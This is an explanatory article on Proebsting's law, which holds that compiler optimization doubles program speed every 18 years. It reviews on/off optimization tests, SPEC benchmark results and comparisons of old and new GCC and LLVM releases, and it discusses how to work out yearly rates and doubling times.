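# How much optimizing compilers have sped up programs over the decades

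## What an optimizing compiler does and what Proebsting claimed

A compiler is a program that translates source code, written in a language such as C or Fortran, into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. An optimizing compiler also rewrites the program to make it run faster without changing what it computes. Researchers have worked on such rewriting since the 1950s. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting claimed that progress in compilers doubles the speed of programs only once every 18 years. People commonly believed at the time that computers themselves doubled in speed every 18 months. Proebsting named his claim Proebsting's law, partly as a joke, and other programmers and researchers have been testing and disputing it ever since.

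Collberg (2009), in *Optimization*, a handout for a compiler course at the University of Arizona, shows the usual phases of a compiler. The compiler splits the program's text into words and symbols, groups these into a tree, checks that the tree makes sense, and turns it into an intermediate code that resembles machine code. It then turns the intermediate code into instructions for one kind of processor. Optimization can happen at several points, and much of it happens on the intermediate code. Some optimizations rewrite a few neighbouring instructions, others a whole function (a named piece of program that other pieces can call), and others several functions together. Despite its name, an optimizing compiler seldom produces the fastest program possible.

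### One loop and three rewrites

The following C code multiplies each of the 1,000 numbers in a list called `a` by the product of `w` and `h`, and adds each result to a running total. A small function, `scale`, does the multiplying.

```c
int scale(int x, int k) { return x * k; }

for (int i = 0; i < 1000; i++)
    total = total + scale(a[i], w * h);
```

Suppose a compiler translates this literally, keeping `i`, `w` and `h` in registers (the few storage slots inside the processor) and `total` and the list in main memory. Each pass through the loop then takes 13 operations, counting every calculation, comparison, copy, jump and memory access as one. Three standard rewrites reduce that to 6.

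| Step | Literal translation | `w * h` moved out | `scale` inlined | `total` in a register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply `w` by `h` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Load `a[i]` from memory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy two values for `scale`, jump to it, jump back | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply `a[i]` by the product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Load `total`, add to it, store it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Raise `i`, compare it with 1,000, jump to the top | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
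| Operations per pass | 13 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Operations for the whole loop | 13,000 | 12,001 | 8,001 | 6,003 |

The product of `w` and `h` is the same on every pass, so the compiler can move the multiplication ahead of the loop and do it once. This is safe only if nothing inside the loop changes `w` or `h`.

Inlining means copying the body of a function into the place that calls it. Here it saves 4,000 operations of overhead, which came from copying the two values, jumping to `scale` and jumping back. Inlining can also make other rewrites possible. Unless the compiler can examine the body of `scale`, it must assume that the function might change `w` or `h`, and so it must leave the multiplication where it is. Real compilers therefore often inline early.

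Keeping `total` in a register removes a load and a store from every pass through the loop and adds only one load before the loop and one store after it. But if `total` shared memory with one of the numbers in the list, the loop would later read an outdated value and the program would compute a different result. Much of an optimizing compiler's work is ruling out problems like this, and where it can't, it has to keep the slower code.

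The loop now takes 6,003 operations instead of 13,000, a reduction by a factor of 2.2. The operation count is only a rough guide to running time, because a load from memory can take far longer than an addition and modern processors carry out several operations at once. A compiler can also unroll the loop. Lecture slides from James Madison University show a loop "unrolled by factor of 4", meaning that each pass handles four elements, so the counter and jump operations run once per four elements instead of once per element. Unrolling this loop the same way would reduce the total to 3,753. The IBM researcher Frances Allen, whom the slides credit with many foundational papers on optimization, had helped to catalogue such transformations by 1971.

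### Levels, benchmarks and speedups

Programmers choose how much a compiler optimizes by setting an optimization level. -O0 does almost no optimization, -O2 is the common choice for finished software, -O3 does more, and -Os favours small code. Kapoulkine (2022), in a blog post titled *On Proebsting's Law*, published timings for a library that processes 3D models, compiled with version 11 of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler system. Reordering a model's data for the graphics chip took 482 milliseconds at -O0 and 181 at -O2. Simplifying a model went from 741 milliseconds to 325, and unpacking a compressed list from 18.9 to 4.6. The times at -O3 were nearly the same as at -O2, at 183, 318 and 4.6 milliseconds. Optimization also made the library slower to build, taking 1.35 seconds at -O2 compared with 0.27 at -O0.

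Speedup is the old time divided by the new time, so a speedup of 2 means twice as fast. Kapoulkine's three tasks sped up by factors of 2.7, 2.3 and 4.1 between -O0 and -O2. Their geometric mean, found by multiplying the n speedups together and taking the nth root, is 2.92. The geometric mean is the suitable average for comparing compilers because it gives the same figure whether one measures how much faster the optimized code is or how much slower the unoptimized code is. The ordinary average changes with the direction of the comparison. It is 3.02 for the speedups, but averaging the ratios of new time to old time and then inverting the result gives 2.84.

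A benchmark is a program run to measure speed. The choice of benchmarks matters a lot, as the spread from 2.3 to 4.1 within a single library suggests. The best-known collection is SPEC CPU, from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, a non-profit body of hardware and software companies, universities and agencies. It issued versions in 1989, 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006, 2017 and 2026. The latest has 52 benchmarks drawn from real applications, including a chess engine, a Python interpreter and the LLVM compiler, and the suites are meant to stress compilers as well as processors and memory (SPEC, 2026). Silber-Chaussumier (2026) explains in *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites* that volunteers from competing firms pick the programs, and that these firms include makers of chips and compilers whose products the suites will rank.

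A SPEC score is a kind of speedup, measured against a fixed reference machine. For each benchmark, SPEC takes the ratio of the reference machine's time to the tested machine's time, then combines the ratios into an overall score by geometric mean. Testers can report a "base" score, with the same compiler settings across programs, or a "peak" score, for which they may tune the settings for each program. Peak scores are usually higher.

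### From a speedup to a yearly rate

A speedup over many years becomes easier to compare with others once it is a yearly rate. If programs get faster by the same fraction g every year, then after t years they run (1 + g)^t times as fast. Setting this equal to the measured speedup S and solving for g gives

g = S^(1/t) − 1

and the doubling time T, the number of years after which (1 + g)^T reaches 2, is

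T = t × ln 2 / ln S

where ln is the natural logarithm. A compiler whose output became 1.5 times as fast over ten years, for instance, improved by 4.1% a year, with a doubling time of 17 years.

Both formulas average the gain over the whole period using only its beginning and end, so a compiler that made all its gains in the first five years gets the same rate as one that reached the same total steadily. This limitation matters for optimizing compilers because catalogues already listed their standard techniques in 1971. A long doubling time may not describe any actual decade very well.

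### The claim of 1998

In 1992, Proebsting, Christopher Fraser and David Hanson published a tool for building code generators, the part of a compiler that selects machine instructions. Proebsting's claim appeared later, on a short web page headed "Compiler Advances Double Computing Power Every 18 Years". *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) dates the claim to 1998. The blog Confabulator reproduced the text in *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's Law* (2005).

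Its argument takes the form of an experiment. Take a favourite set of benchmarks and a state-of-the-art optimizing compiler, and run the benchmarks with optimization on and then with optimization off. The ratio between the two times, Proebsting wrote, represents "the entirety of the contribution of compiler optimizations" to the speed of those programs. The page reports no measurements. Proebsting assumed a ratio of about 4 for typical real-world applications, and assumed further that people had been working on compiler optimization for about 36 years. The rest is arithmetic. A factor of 4 is two doublings, and two doublings in 36 years make one every 18:

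T = 36 × ln 2 / ln 4 = 18 years

g = 4^(1/36) − 1 = 3.9% a year

Proebsting rounded the rate to 4%.

The doubling time is sensitive to both the speedup ratio and the starting date. It would be 12 years with a ratio of 8 and 36 years with a ratio of 2. The starting date is also uncertain. Scott, who carried out the experiment three years later, dates the beginning of research on optimizing compilers to 1955. The field would then have been 43 years old in 1998, and a ratio of 4 would give a doubling time of 21.5 years.

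The experiment uses the difference between two settings of one modern compiler to measure several decades of progress. Its larger assumption is that the modern compiler at -O0 produces code about as good as compilers did at the start of the period. If the modern compiler produces better code even with optimization off, the ratio understates the progress. If early programmers wrote or compiled code that was more efficient than today's -O0 output, the ratio overstates the progress by including gains that already existed at the start.

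By Scott's account, Proebsting chose the constants 4 and 36 to arrive at 18 years, echoing the 18 months of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, had observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace, which he eventually put at two years. *Moore's Law*, a textbook chapter from Chemeketa Community College, distinguishes this from the popular version, in which overall processing power doubles every 18 months. The popular version was the common one in the late 1990s. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, an essay of that period, Bell and Gray wrote that memory chips had doubled in capacity every year and a half since 1972, or grown by 60% a year and a factor of 100 each decade, and called this Moore's law. Proebsting used the same 60% for the growth of hardware speed and compared it with his 4%, which doubles speed every 18 years and so raises it by a factor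 of 1.5 over ten years.

The law is a pun backed by a rough calculation, and readers have mostly taken it that way. Proebsting ended the derivation with "QED", though it rests on two round guesses. Kapoulkine calls the law "a bit tongue in cheek". Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, remark that the allusion to Moore's law "was funnier" when hardware was still delivering large gains every year. On his university home page, *Todd A. Proebsting*, Proebsting lists the law under "Vanity", admits to naming it after himself, and guesses that nobody would have noticed it if people with funding for compiler optimization research hadn't protested. The same page makes the looser claim that compiler optimizations have yielded yearly gains an order of magnitude smaller than those of hardware. This version would hold even if the 4 and the 36 were well off. At a ratio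 of 8, the compiler's rate would be about 6% a year, still a tenth of the hardware figure.

Proebsting's conclusion was serious, though. Proebsting suggested on the web page that if optimization contributes so little, perhaps research on programming languages should concentrate on something else, and that programmer productivity might be "a more fruitful arena". Proebsting (2002) was more definite four years later. In the slides for a November 2002 talk, *Disruptive Programming Language Technologies*, Proebsting called faster programs through compiler optimization the least important open problem in programming languages, and programmer productivity the most important. Proebsting used "productivity" to mean writing programs correctly, quickly and easily, which lowers development and support costs and gets products to market sooner.

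In the slides, Proebsting gives two reasons for ranking optimization low, neither of which depends on the 18-year figure. The first is that "Moore's Law suffices", meaning that anyone who wants a faster program can wait for a faster machine. This holds only while hardware keeps improving at the same pace. The second is that algorithms and design make the big difference. In the loop above, for example, a programmer who adds up the list first and multiplies once at the end saves 999 multiplications, whatever the compiler does. Proebsting also challenged the audience to name one significant software product that had needed compiler optimization to be viable.

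Proebsting also pointed to popular languages as evidence. Perl, Python, Visual Basic and Java had all won large followings with, in Proebsting's view, almost nothing new from the topics that academic research favoured, including optimization. They succeeded because they solved practical problems, and although several were slow, faster hardware made that matter less without any effort from their designers. Proebsting predicted that the next big language would also be slower than the one it replaced, because engineers would have relentlessly optimized the older language and the new one would have to offer something other than speed. Proebsting's own work at Microsoft reflected this view and included leading the addition of iterators to the language C#, which make it easier to write loops over collections of data.

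It is harder to say how fast productivity was growing. *Yannis's Law* (2003), a web page modelled on Proebsting's, proposed that it doubles every six years. The evidence was a small indexing program. A 1972 paper said it would take a good programmer a week or two to write, and *Yannis's Law* estimated that a good programmer in 2003 should finish it in an hour or two. That is a factor of 40 in 31 years, or 12.6% a year by the formula above, three times Proebsting's rate for compilers. The figure rests on one program and one person's estimate of how long it ought to take, and the page attributes part of the gain to faster machines, which let programmers ignore low-level overhead and choose convenient solutions over efficient ones.

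## Testing the claim by switching optimization off

In 2001 Kevin Scott, at the University of Virginia, ran the experiment Proebsting had proposed and measured the speedup Proebsting had only assumed. This on/off test compares one compiler's output with optimization on and off.

Under the law, as Scott puts it, a program from a 25-year-old optimizing compiler should run about 2.5 times slower than the same program from a current one. The test, however, uses only a current compiler at -O0, so it is easy to run, but its result is hard to interpret.

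### The measurements

Scott used a Digital Personal Workstation 600au with a 600 MHz Alpha 21164 processor and 320 megabytes of memory. The programs came from the 1995 edition of SPEC CPU, which comprises SPECint95, eight C programs that mostly handle whole numbers and text, and SPECfp95, ten scientific Fortran programs that mostly use floating-point numbers, the computer's approximation to decimals.

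Scott used the manufacturer's reported peak scores for a nearly identical machine as the optimized figures, reasoning that a vendor will find the settings that give its own product the best scores. Scott got the unoptimized figures by compiling the programs at -O0, running them three times on an otherwise idle machine and averaging the results.

Under SPEC's (1994) rules, the reference machine for this suite was a SPARCstation 10 Model 40. Dividing one score by another cancels the reference time and leaves the speedup. The program m88ksim, for example, takes 1,900 seconds on the reference machine. The manufacturer's tuned version took 90 seconds, for a score of 21.2. Scott's unoptimized version scored 4.2, or about 450 seconds, so the speedup is 5.0.

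The table gives the results for all eight integer programs. It also includes the manufacturer's base scores, from the SPEC (1997) report that Scott used for the peak scores.

| Program | Task | Peak | Base | -O0 | Peak ÷ -O0 | Base ÷ -O0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | Plays the game of Go | 19.5 | 19.1 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| m88ksim | Simulates a processor | 21.2 | 16.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
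| gcc | Compiles C code | 15.6 | 13.6 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| compress | Compresses text | 16.3 | 13.3 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| li | Interprets Lisp | 16.5 | 13.9 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| ijpeg | Compresses images | 17.7 | 18.2 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| perl | Interprets Perl | 21.7 | 19.6 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| vortex | Runs a database | 19.3 | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Arithmetic mean | | | | | 3.3 | 2.9 |

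The average speedup was 3.3, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Only m88ksim reached the factor of 4 that Proebsting had assumed for typical applications.

The floating-point programs gained far more and varied far more. Their base scores come from a companion report by SPEC (1997).

| Program | Task | Peak | Base | -O0 | Peak ÷ -O0 | Base ÷ -O0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomcatv | Generates a mesh | 28.3 | 24.3 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
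| swim | Models shallow water | 36.9 | 28.1 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| su2cor | Quantum physics | 10.9 | 10.8 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| hydro2d | Astrophysical gas flow | 9.8 | 9.7 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| mgrid | Solves equations on a 3D grid | 18.6 | 17.3 | 1.1 | 16.9 | 15.7 |
| applu | Solves differential equations | 10.4 | 9.9 | 0.6 | 17.3 | 16.5 |
| turb3d | Simulates turbulence | 24.4 | 24.3 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
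| apsi | Models air pollution | 25.3 | 24.7 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| fpppp | Quantum chemistry | 51.3 | 48.4 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Arithmetic mean | | | | | 8.1 | 7.6 |

The average ratio is 8.1, with a standard deviation of 5.4, but it would be only 5.6 without two programs, mgrid and applu. The manufacturer's version of applu finished in three and a half minutes, while Scott's unoptimized version took about an hour. The unoptimized version's score of 0.6 has only one significant digit, so the true ratio for applu could be anywhere from 16 to 19.

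Scott expected scientific programs to benefit more. They spend most of their time in loops over large arrays, and a literal translation computes the memory address of every array element from scratch on every pass. An optimizing compiler can move most of that work ahead of the loop, so that it is done only once.

The results cover every program in SPECfp95 except wave5, a plasma simulation, and Scott gives no reason for leaving it out. If wave5's ratio fell within the range of the other nine, the average for all ten would lie between 7.7 and 9.1.

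### From ratios to yearly rates

Counting from 1955, Scott spread the gains over 45 years. For the integer programs, the formulas for the doubling time and the yearly rate give

T = 45 × ln 2 / ln 3.3 = 26 years

g = 3.3^(1/45) − 1 = 2.7% a year

Scott's figure is 2.8% a year. Scott also considered the assumption that useful research began only in the mid-1960s. A factor of 3.3 over 35 years is 3.5% a year (Scott has 3.6%), with a doubling time of 20 years. These differences are too small to matter.

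The floating-point figures have a larger discrepancy. Scott reports an improvement of 4.9% a year over 45 years and a doubling time of 16 years, but at 4.9% a year speed doubles in 14.5 years, and doubling in 16 years takes only 4.4% a year. The choice of average may explain the mismatch. The arithmetic mean of 8.1, the only one Scott printed, gives 4.8% and 15 years. The geometric mean of the same nine ratios is 6.9, which gives 4.4% and 16 years. Since the geometric mean is the suitable average for ratios, 16 years is the better figure. For the integer programs the choice hardly matters, because the geometric mean is 3.2 and the doubling time is still 26 years.

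| Programs | Average speedup | Assumed period | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | 3.3 (arithmetic) | 1955–2000 | 2.7% | 26 years |
| Integer | 3.3 (arithmetic) | 1965–2000 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Floating-point | 8.1 (arithmetic) | 1955–2000 | 4.8% | 15 years |
| Floating-point | 6.9 (geometric) | 1955–2000 | 4.4% | 16 years |
| Floating-point | 6.9 (geometric) | 1965–2000 | 5.7% | 13 years |

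Scott concluded that the law is "probably true" and the reality "somewhat grimmer" than Proebsting had supposed. This fairly describes the integer programs. The floating-point programs improved faster than the law predicts from either starting date, though Scott calculated their rate only from the earlier one. Every figure in the table is still far below the 60% a year that Scott quotes for hardware.

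### Uneven comparisons

Optimization was not the only difference between the optimized and unoptimized programs. One other difference is that the manufacturer tuned the settings for each program to get the peak scores, while the -O0 runs used one setting throughout. Using the base scores instead lowers the average speedup from 3.3 to 2.9 for the integer programs and from 8.1 to 7.6 for the floating-point ones. The integer doubling time rises from 26 years to 29. The speedup increases for one program, ijpeg, because its tuned version was slightly slower than the base version.

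All the integer runs, both base and peak, used some form of profile-guided optimization, which means compiling a program a second time using a record of which parts ran most in a trial run. For gcc and li, the peak settings also stored memory addresses in 32 bits instead of 64. This saves memory and can save time, but it doesn't work for programs that need a larger address space. SPEC permits both techniques. For peak runs, it also permits "assertion flags", which tell the compiler to assume that a program has some property, for instance that two pointers never refer to the same memory. If the assumption is false, the program can crash or compute a wrong answer, so SPEC bans these flags from base runs.

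Scott chose peak scores because they were the highest reported performance. They are suitable for measuring everything that optimization can do, but the law is about typical programs, and few people tune those this way. In *Measurement and Analysis of C and C++ Performance* (1998), Rotithor, Harris and Davis, compiler engineers at the manufacturer, report that applications often ran slower than standard benchmarks had led customers to expect. Some users also avoided optimization entirely after bad experiences with compiler bugs. So 3.3 is probably too high for ordinary software.

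A more serious flaw in the floating-point test is that it used two different compilers. The optimized programs came from Digital's Fortran compiler, working with a preprocessor called KAP that restructures loops. Scott produced the unoptimized ones with the GNU Fortran compiler. The measured ratio is therefore the speedup from Digital's optimizer multiplied by the ratio of GNU's unoptimized running time to Digital's. Only the speedup belongs in an on/off test. If GNU's unoptimized code was 1.5 times slower than Digital's would have been, the true average speedup was 5.4 instead of 8.1, and the doubling time was 18.5 years instead of 15.

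Scott did not measure that difference, but some indirect evidence exists. In January 2000 Brad Lucier of Purdue University tried GNU Fortran on an Alpha machine with the next edition of the SPEC programs, and found the results for mgrid and apsi embarrassingly bad even at -O3. Moene (2000), a meteorologist at the Dutch weather service, replied in *Re: Estimated SPEC2000 results for gcc+alpha* that most of mgrid's time in the 1995 edition went into one loop of basic arithmetic, so a faster mathematical library would not help. Unrolling had not helped either, probably because the loops were too large for the compiler to unroll. This suggests that GNU Fortran translated such loops poorly, and mgrid has one of the two extreme ratios in Scott's results. But Lucier's runs had optimization on, so they don't measure the compiler's performance at -O0, and apsi's ratio of 6.8 is unremarkable. The floating-point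 average is probably too high, by an unknown amount.

Both sets of runs in the integer test used Digital's C compiler, version 5.6 for the manufacturer's optimized runs and version 5.8 for the -O0 runs. If the newer version optimized better, the ratio is slightly too low.

### Optimization at -O0

A larger bias in the same direction comes from the -O0 setting. At -O0, Digital's C compiler still did peephole optimization, which replaces short runs of neighbouring instructions with better ones. Its code generator also compared different instruction sequences for each expression and picked the most efficient. Proebsting's 1992 tool builds similar code generators, so the test's unoptimized baseline already contains some of the field's progress, including a technique that Proebsting worked on.

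Scott acknowledged this "appearance of bias" but defended the test on the grounds that both techniques are nearly as old as the field. Researchers had described sophisticated code generation for expressions by the late 1950s and peephole optimization by 1965, though compilers may have used peephole optimization earlier. Scott added that the rate stays low even when counted from the mid-1960s.

If -O0 resembles a compiler from about 1965, the gains belong to the 35 years after that, and 3.5% a year is a more consistent figure than 2.7%. But the age of an idea is little evidence of how well early compilers applied it. A code generator from 1998 could draw on four decades of refinement, none of which the test counts as progress.

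A doubling time of 18 years means a speedup of 5.7 over 45 years. For the integer programs to have sped up that much, code from Digital's compiler at -O0 would have to be 1.7 times as fast as code from a 1955 compiler. A bias that large seems quite possible.

The on/off ratio is also biased in the opposite direction, exaggerating progress to the extent that -O0 code is slow for the sake of debugging. Programmers use -O0 mainly while looking for errors. Rotithor and colleagues describe a "debug mode" in which the compiler typically turns optimization off and records where each variable is stored. They preferred to measure compilation speed in this mode and program speed in production mode. At -O0, compilers commonly write every variable back to memory after each statement, so that a programmer can stop the program anywhere and inspect it. People writing early compilers, for slow machines with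 little memory, had no reason to waste time like that on purpose.

### The missing baseline

A comparison with a true unoptimized version of a program could correct these biases, but Lopes and Regehr argue in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* that no such version exists. They call tracking the gap between unoptimized and optimized code over time an "obvious but wrong" way of examining the law, because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. Every compiler has to choose instructions and decide where to put values, and there is no natural point at which doing this sensibly becomes optimization. The speed of -O0 code therefore depends on what the compiler's developers decided to include.

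Suppose a program takes 10 seconds at -O0 and 3 seconds at -O2, a ratio of 3.3. In the next release, the compiler's developers add an optimization to -O0 that takes little compile time, and the -O0 program now runs in 8 seconds. The ratio falls to 2.7. By the on/off test, compilers now contribute less than before, even though the -O0 program is faster and the -O2 program is unchanged. If the developers instead made -O0 code slower to help with debugging, the ratio would rise without any improvement at -O2.

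A recent compiler project gives some idea of how much the baseline can vary. *TPDE* (Schwarz, Kamm and Engelke, 2025) describes a new back end for LLVM, the part that turns intermediate code into machine instructions, designed to compile as fast as possible. On SPEC's 2017 integer programs, it compiled 8 to 24 times as fast as LLVM at -O0, and the resulting programs were no more than 9% faster or slower than LLVM's. The new back end first does a quick analysis to find when the program last needs each value, so that it can reuse registers and avoid needless stores to memory. One could call this analysis a small optimization or just competent translation.

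A 9% change in the baseline would move Scott's integer rate only from 2.7% a year to 2.5% or 2.9%. But Schwarz and colleagues were trying to match the quality of LLVM's code, using modern methods on the same processors. A compiler from 1955 or 1965 could differ from a modern -O0 by much more, and an on/off test can't show by how much.

The test also cannot show when the gains arrived. Scott would have measured the same ratio in 2001 if compilers had reached the whole factor of 3.3 by 1975 and then stopped improving. The timing matters because Proebsting's advice that researchers should turn to other problems depends on what further work on optimization would bring. Recent progress is a better guide to that than an average going back to 1955.

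An on/off test is a good measure of how much a particular optimizer helps someone using it now. On this Alpha machine, the integer programs ran about 3 times slower with optimization off. The same number is also good enough evidence about history to rule out fast progress. At 10% a year, compilers would have sped programs up by a factor of 73 in 45 years, and early compilers would have had to produce integer code 22 times slower than Digital's -O0 output, which is hard to believe. Slower rates are much harder to tell apart. Over the same period, 2% a year implies a total speedup of 2.4, and 4% implies 5.8. An error of less than a factor of 2 in the baseline is enough to turn the measured 3.3 into either.

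## Testing the claim by running old and new compilers on one machine

Another way to test Proebsting's law is to compare an old release of a compiler with a new one. The tester compiles the same source code with both releases, with optimization on, then runs the resulting programs on the same machine and divides the old running time by the new. This test is more direct than switching optimization off because it measures what a programmer gains by upgrading, ties the gain to particular years, and doesn't depend on the quality of -O0 code.

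If the law held, a compiler released t years after another would produce code 2^(t/18) times as fast. That is a gain of 8% after two years, 21% after five and 47% after ten.

*Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* calls comparing old and new compilers on one machine the obvious experiment, but says it is hard to do over more than a few years because every compiler has to support the same platform and benchmarks. Kapoulkine ran into this problem when trying to test LLVM 1.0, which came only as a 32-bit program, needed files that the test system lacked, and crashed on part of the source code. No test described here starts before 2003, whereas Proebsting's calculation covered roughly 1962 to 1998. These tests can therefore show whether compilers have kept up Proebsting's rate since 2003, but they can't confirm or refute the original average.

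### The same settings for every release

Vladimir Makarov, an engineer at Red Hat, has compared many releases of GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, which includes the Fortran compiler in Scott's test. GCC's web page on benchmarks (2023) lists Makarov's results among those that people update regularly to see whether new optimizations make a difference. One set compares nine releases from 2003 to 2010 on one computer, using the SPEC programs of 2000. Makarov compiled the 12 integer programs as 32-bit code for a Pentium 4 processor. The 64-bit tests cover only the last six releases but add 14 floating-point programs.

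The scores of three integer programs in 32-bit code show how slowly and unevenly GCC improved. Higher is faster.

| GCC release | gzip (compression) | vpr (circuit layout) | gcc (compiling C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2.3 | 933 | 562 | 1,087 |
| 3.3.6 | 932 | 561 | 1,084 |
| 3.4.6 | 957 | 577 | 1,159 |
| 4.0.4 | 922 | 576 | 1,135 |
| 4.1.2 | 933 | 586 | 1,133 |
| 4.2.4 | 939 | 585 | 1,102 |
| 4.3.1 | 917 | 576 | 1,146 |
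| 4.4.0 | 969 | 589 | 1,189 |
| 4.5.0 | 955 | 588 | 1,211 |

Over the whole period gzip gained 2%, vpr 5% and gcc 11%, and each of them lost speed in several of the upgrades.

Derek Jones analysed the full set in *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* (2012). Jones converted each score to a percentage change from the earliest release and fitted a straight line through the releases, using a model that allows for differences between programs. For the integer programs, speed rose by about 0.6% per release in 32-bit code (standard error 0.2) and 1.4% in 64-bit code (standard error 0.3). The choice between -O2 and -O3 made almost no difference. A new GCC series appeared about once a year, so these are roughly yearly rates, at which speed would double in about 120 years for 32-bit code and 50 years for 64-bit code.

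For floating-point programs written in C, Jones again found a rate of 1.4% per release in 64-bit code but 12% in 32-bit code, which would double speed in six years. The 12% figure is weak evidence of rapid progress. It comes from only four programs and has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be half as high or lower. Jones doesn't explain the figure, and the description of the data mentions floating-point runs only for 64-bit code.

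A single program can produce a jump like this. *spec2k comparison of gcc 4.1 and 4.2 on AMD K8* (Belyshev, 2007) compared a development version of GCC 4.2 with version 4.1 on the same SPEC suite. One program, galgel, gained 80%, and almost all the other differences were within the noise. If that gain means galgel ran 1.8 times as fast, it alone would raise the geometric mean of the 14 floating-point programs by 4%, as much as the law predicts for a year.

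*GCC-4.5.0 comparison with previous releases* (2010), Makarov's message to the GCC mailing list about the newest release in the set, reports average gains over the previous release of 1 to 2%, and up to 4% for 64-bit floating-point code at -O2. These gains are consistent with Jones's slow rates.

Wichmann (2011) found even less progress with different programs. The test averaged 30 runs of each of seven small programs, most of which exercise a single algorithm such as matrix multiplication or data compression. Five of the seven ran at least as fast when compiled with GCC 3.4.6, from 2006, as with GCC 4.6.0, from 2011. The other two, which compress data and calculate planetary positions, were clearly faster with the newer version. A program that searches for the minimum of a function slowed down at version 4.5.0 and stayed slow.

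Jones concluded from Makarov's data that either seven years of new optimizations had made no significant difference, or SPEC programs compiled at -O2 or -O3 were no longer a reliable way to detect one. GCC's developers had been running these programs for years and had probably already dealt with the patterns in them. -O2 and -O3 also leave out many optimizations. In GCC 4.5.0, -O2 turned on 91 of 174 optimization options and -O3 only seven more. Neither turned on link-time optimization, which optimizes a program's source files together instead of one at a time.

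### Letting each release use the whole processor

Readers of Jones's analysis objected that the Pentium 4 was an old target and that a newer compiler's main advantage might be its ability to use newer processors. Two years later, in *The importance of using a fresh version of GCC* (2014), Makarov tested something close to this by comparing three GCC releases on an Intel Haswell processor, each with options that came close to its best performance.

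| SPEC programs of 2000 | GCC 4.2 | GCC 4.4 | GCC 4.8 | Speedup, 4.2 to 4.8 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, 64-bit | 3,832 | 3,945 | 4,228 | 1.10 | 41 years |
| Floating-point, 64-bit | 5,001 | 5,508 | 6,040 | 1.21 | 21 years |
| Integer, 32-bit | 3,468 | 3,636 | 4,184 | 1.21 | 21 years |
| Floating-point, 32-bit | 4,251 | 4,933 | 5,420 | 1.28 | 17 years |

The doubling times are based on the 5.8 years between the first releases of GCC 4.2 in May 2007 and GCC 4.8 in March 2013. The yearly gains range from 1.7% to 4.3%, and one of the four results slightly exceeds Proebsting's 4%.

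GCC 4.8 had several advantages in this test that fixed settings would have hidden. It could do link-time optimization, which the older two releases lacked, and it supported Haswell's AVX2 vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. The older releases could not target Haswell specifically, so Makarov compiled for the closest processor model they supported.

Whether to credit the compiler with such gains is partly a matter of definition. GCC's developers had to add support for the new instructions, and without that work most programs would not have used them. But Intel also had to build the circuits, and the same compiler work would have gained nothing on a machine from 2003. A programmer deciding whether to upgrade the compiler on a new machine should count the whole gain, while someone trying to separate compiler progress from hardware progress should count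 less of it.

*Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 14* (Jambor, Hubička and colleagues, 2025), a guide by engineers at the Linux company SUSE and the chipmaker AMD, compares GCC 7.5 with GCC 14.2 on a recent AMD processor. Both the integer and the floating-point programs of the 2017 SPEC suite ran faster when compiled with the newer version. The engineers attribute much of the benefit to wider vector instructions, which were 128 bits in the old compiler's code and up to 512 in the new one's. Other gains were unrelated to vectors. A chess program sped up mainly because the newer GCC had better code for counting the zeros at the end of a binary number, which the program does often. Another program gained because GCC created specialized copies of its busiest function for different calls.

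A later guide by the same team, *Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 15*, compares GCC 13.4 with GCC 15.2. This comparison is cleaner because both versions support the processor in the test. The two series are two years apart. With link-time optimization, the average score on the ten integer programs rose by 5.9%, or 2.9% a year. At that rate, the score would double in 24 years.

Part of even this gain came from fixing a slowdown in GCC 13. That version could already use 512-bit vectors on x264, a video encoder, but they made it slower. A 512-bit vector holds 64 one-byte values, so a loop over fewer values can't use it, and any values left over in a longer loop need separate handling. GCC 15 handles the leftovers with successively narrower vectors. Upgrading from a compiler that had never used the wide vectors would therefore have gained less.

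The floating-point programs varied more. An image-processing program ran 39% faster with GCC 15, while a fluid simulation lost 45% of its speed when compiled with link-time optimization. Jambor and colleagues traced the slowdown to where the program's busiest loop happened to be placed in memory. Moving the start of the function that contained the loop avoided the slowdown.

### Ten years on other code

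Testing programs outside SPEC avoids the problem that compilers have already been tuned for the benchmark. Kapoulkine compared LLVM 2.7, from April 2010, with LLVM 11, from 2020, on the 3D model library described earlier. LLVM 2.7 was the first release in which Clang, LLVM's front end for C and C++, could handle C++. Kapoulkine compiled only the library with each version and the rest of the test program with a modern compiler, so any difference came from the library's code.

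| Task at -O2 | LLVM 2.7 | LLVM 11 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reindex | 92 ms | 86 ms | 1.07 |
| Cache | 175 ms | 183 ms | 0.96 |
| CacheFifo | 49 ms | 48 ms | 1.02 |
| Overdraw | 57 ms | 52 ms | 1.10 |
| Stripify | 46 ms | 36 ms | 1.28 |
| Meshlets | 519 ms | 545 ms | 0.95 |
| Adjacency | 250 ms | 188 ms | 1.33 |
| Simplify | 380 ms | 323 ms | 1.18 |
| SimplifySloppy | 61 ms | 45 ms | 1.36 |
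| SpatialSort | 22 ms | 19 ms | 1.16 |
| IndexEncode | 29 ms | 26 ms | 1.12 |
| IndexDecode | 5.2 ms | 4.6 ms | 1.13 |
| Geometric mean | | | 1.13 |

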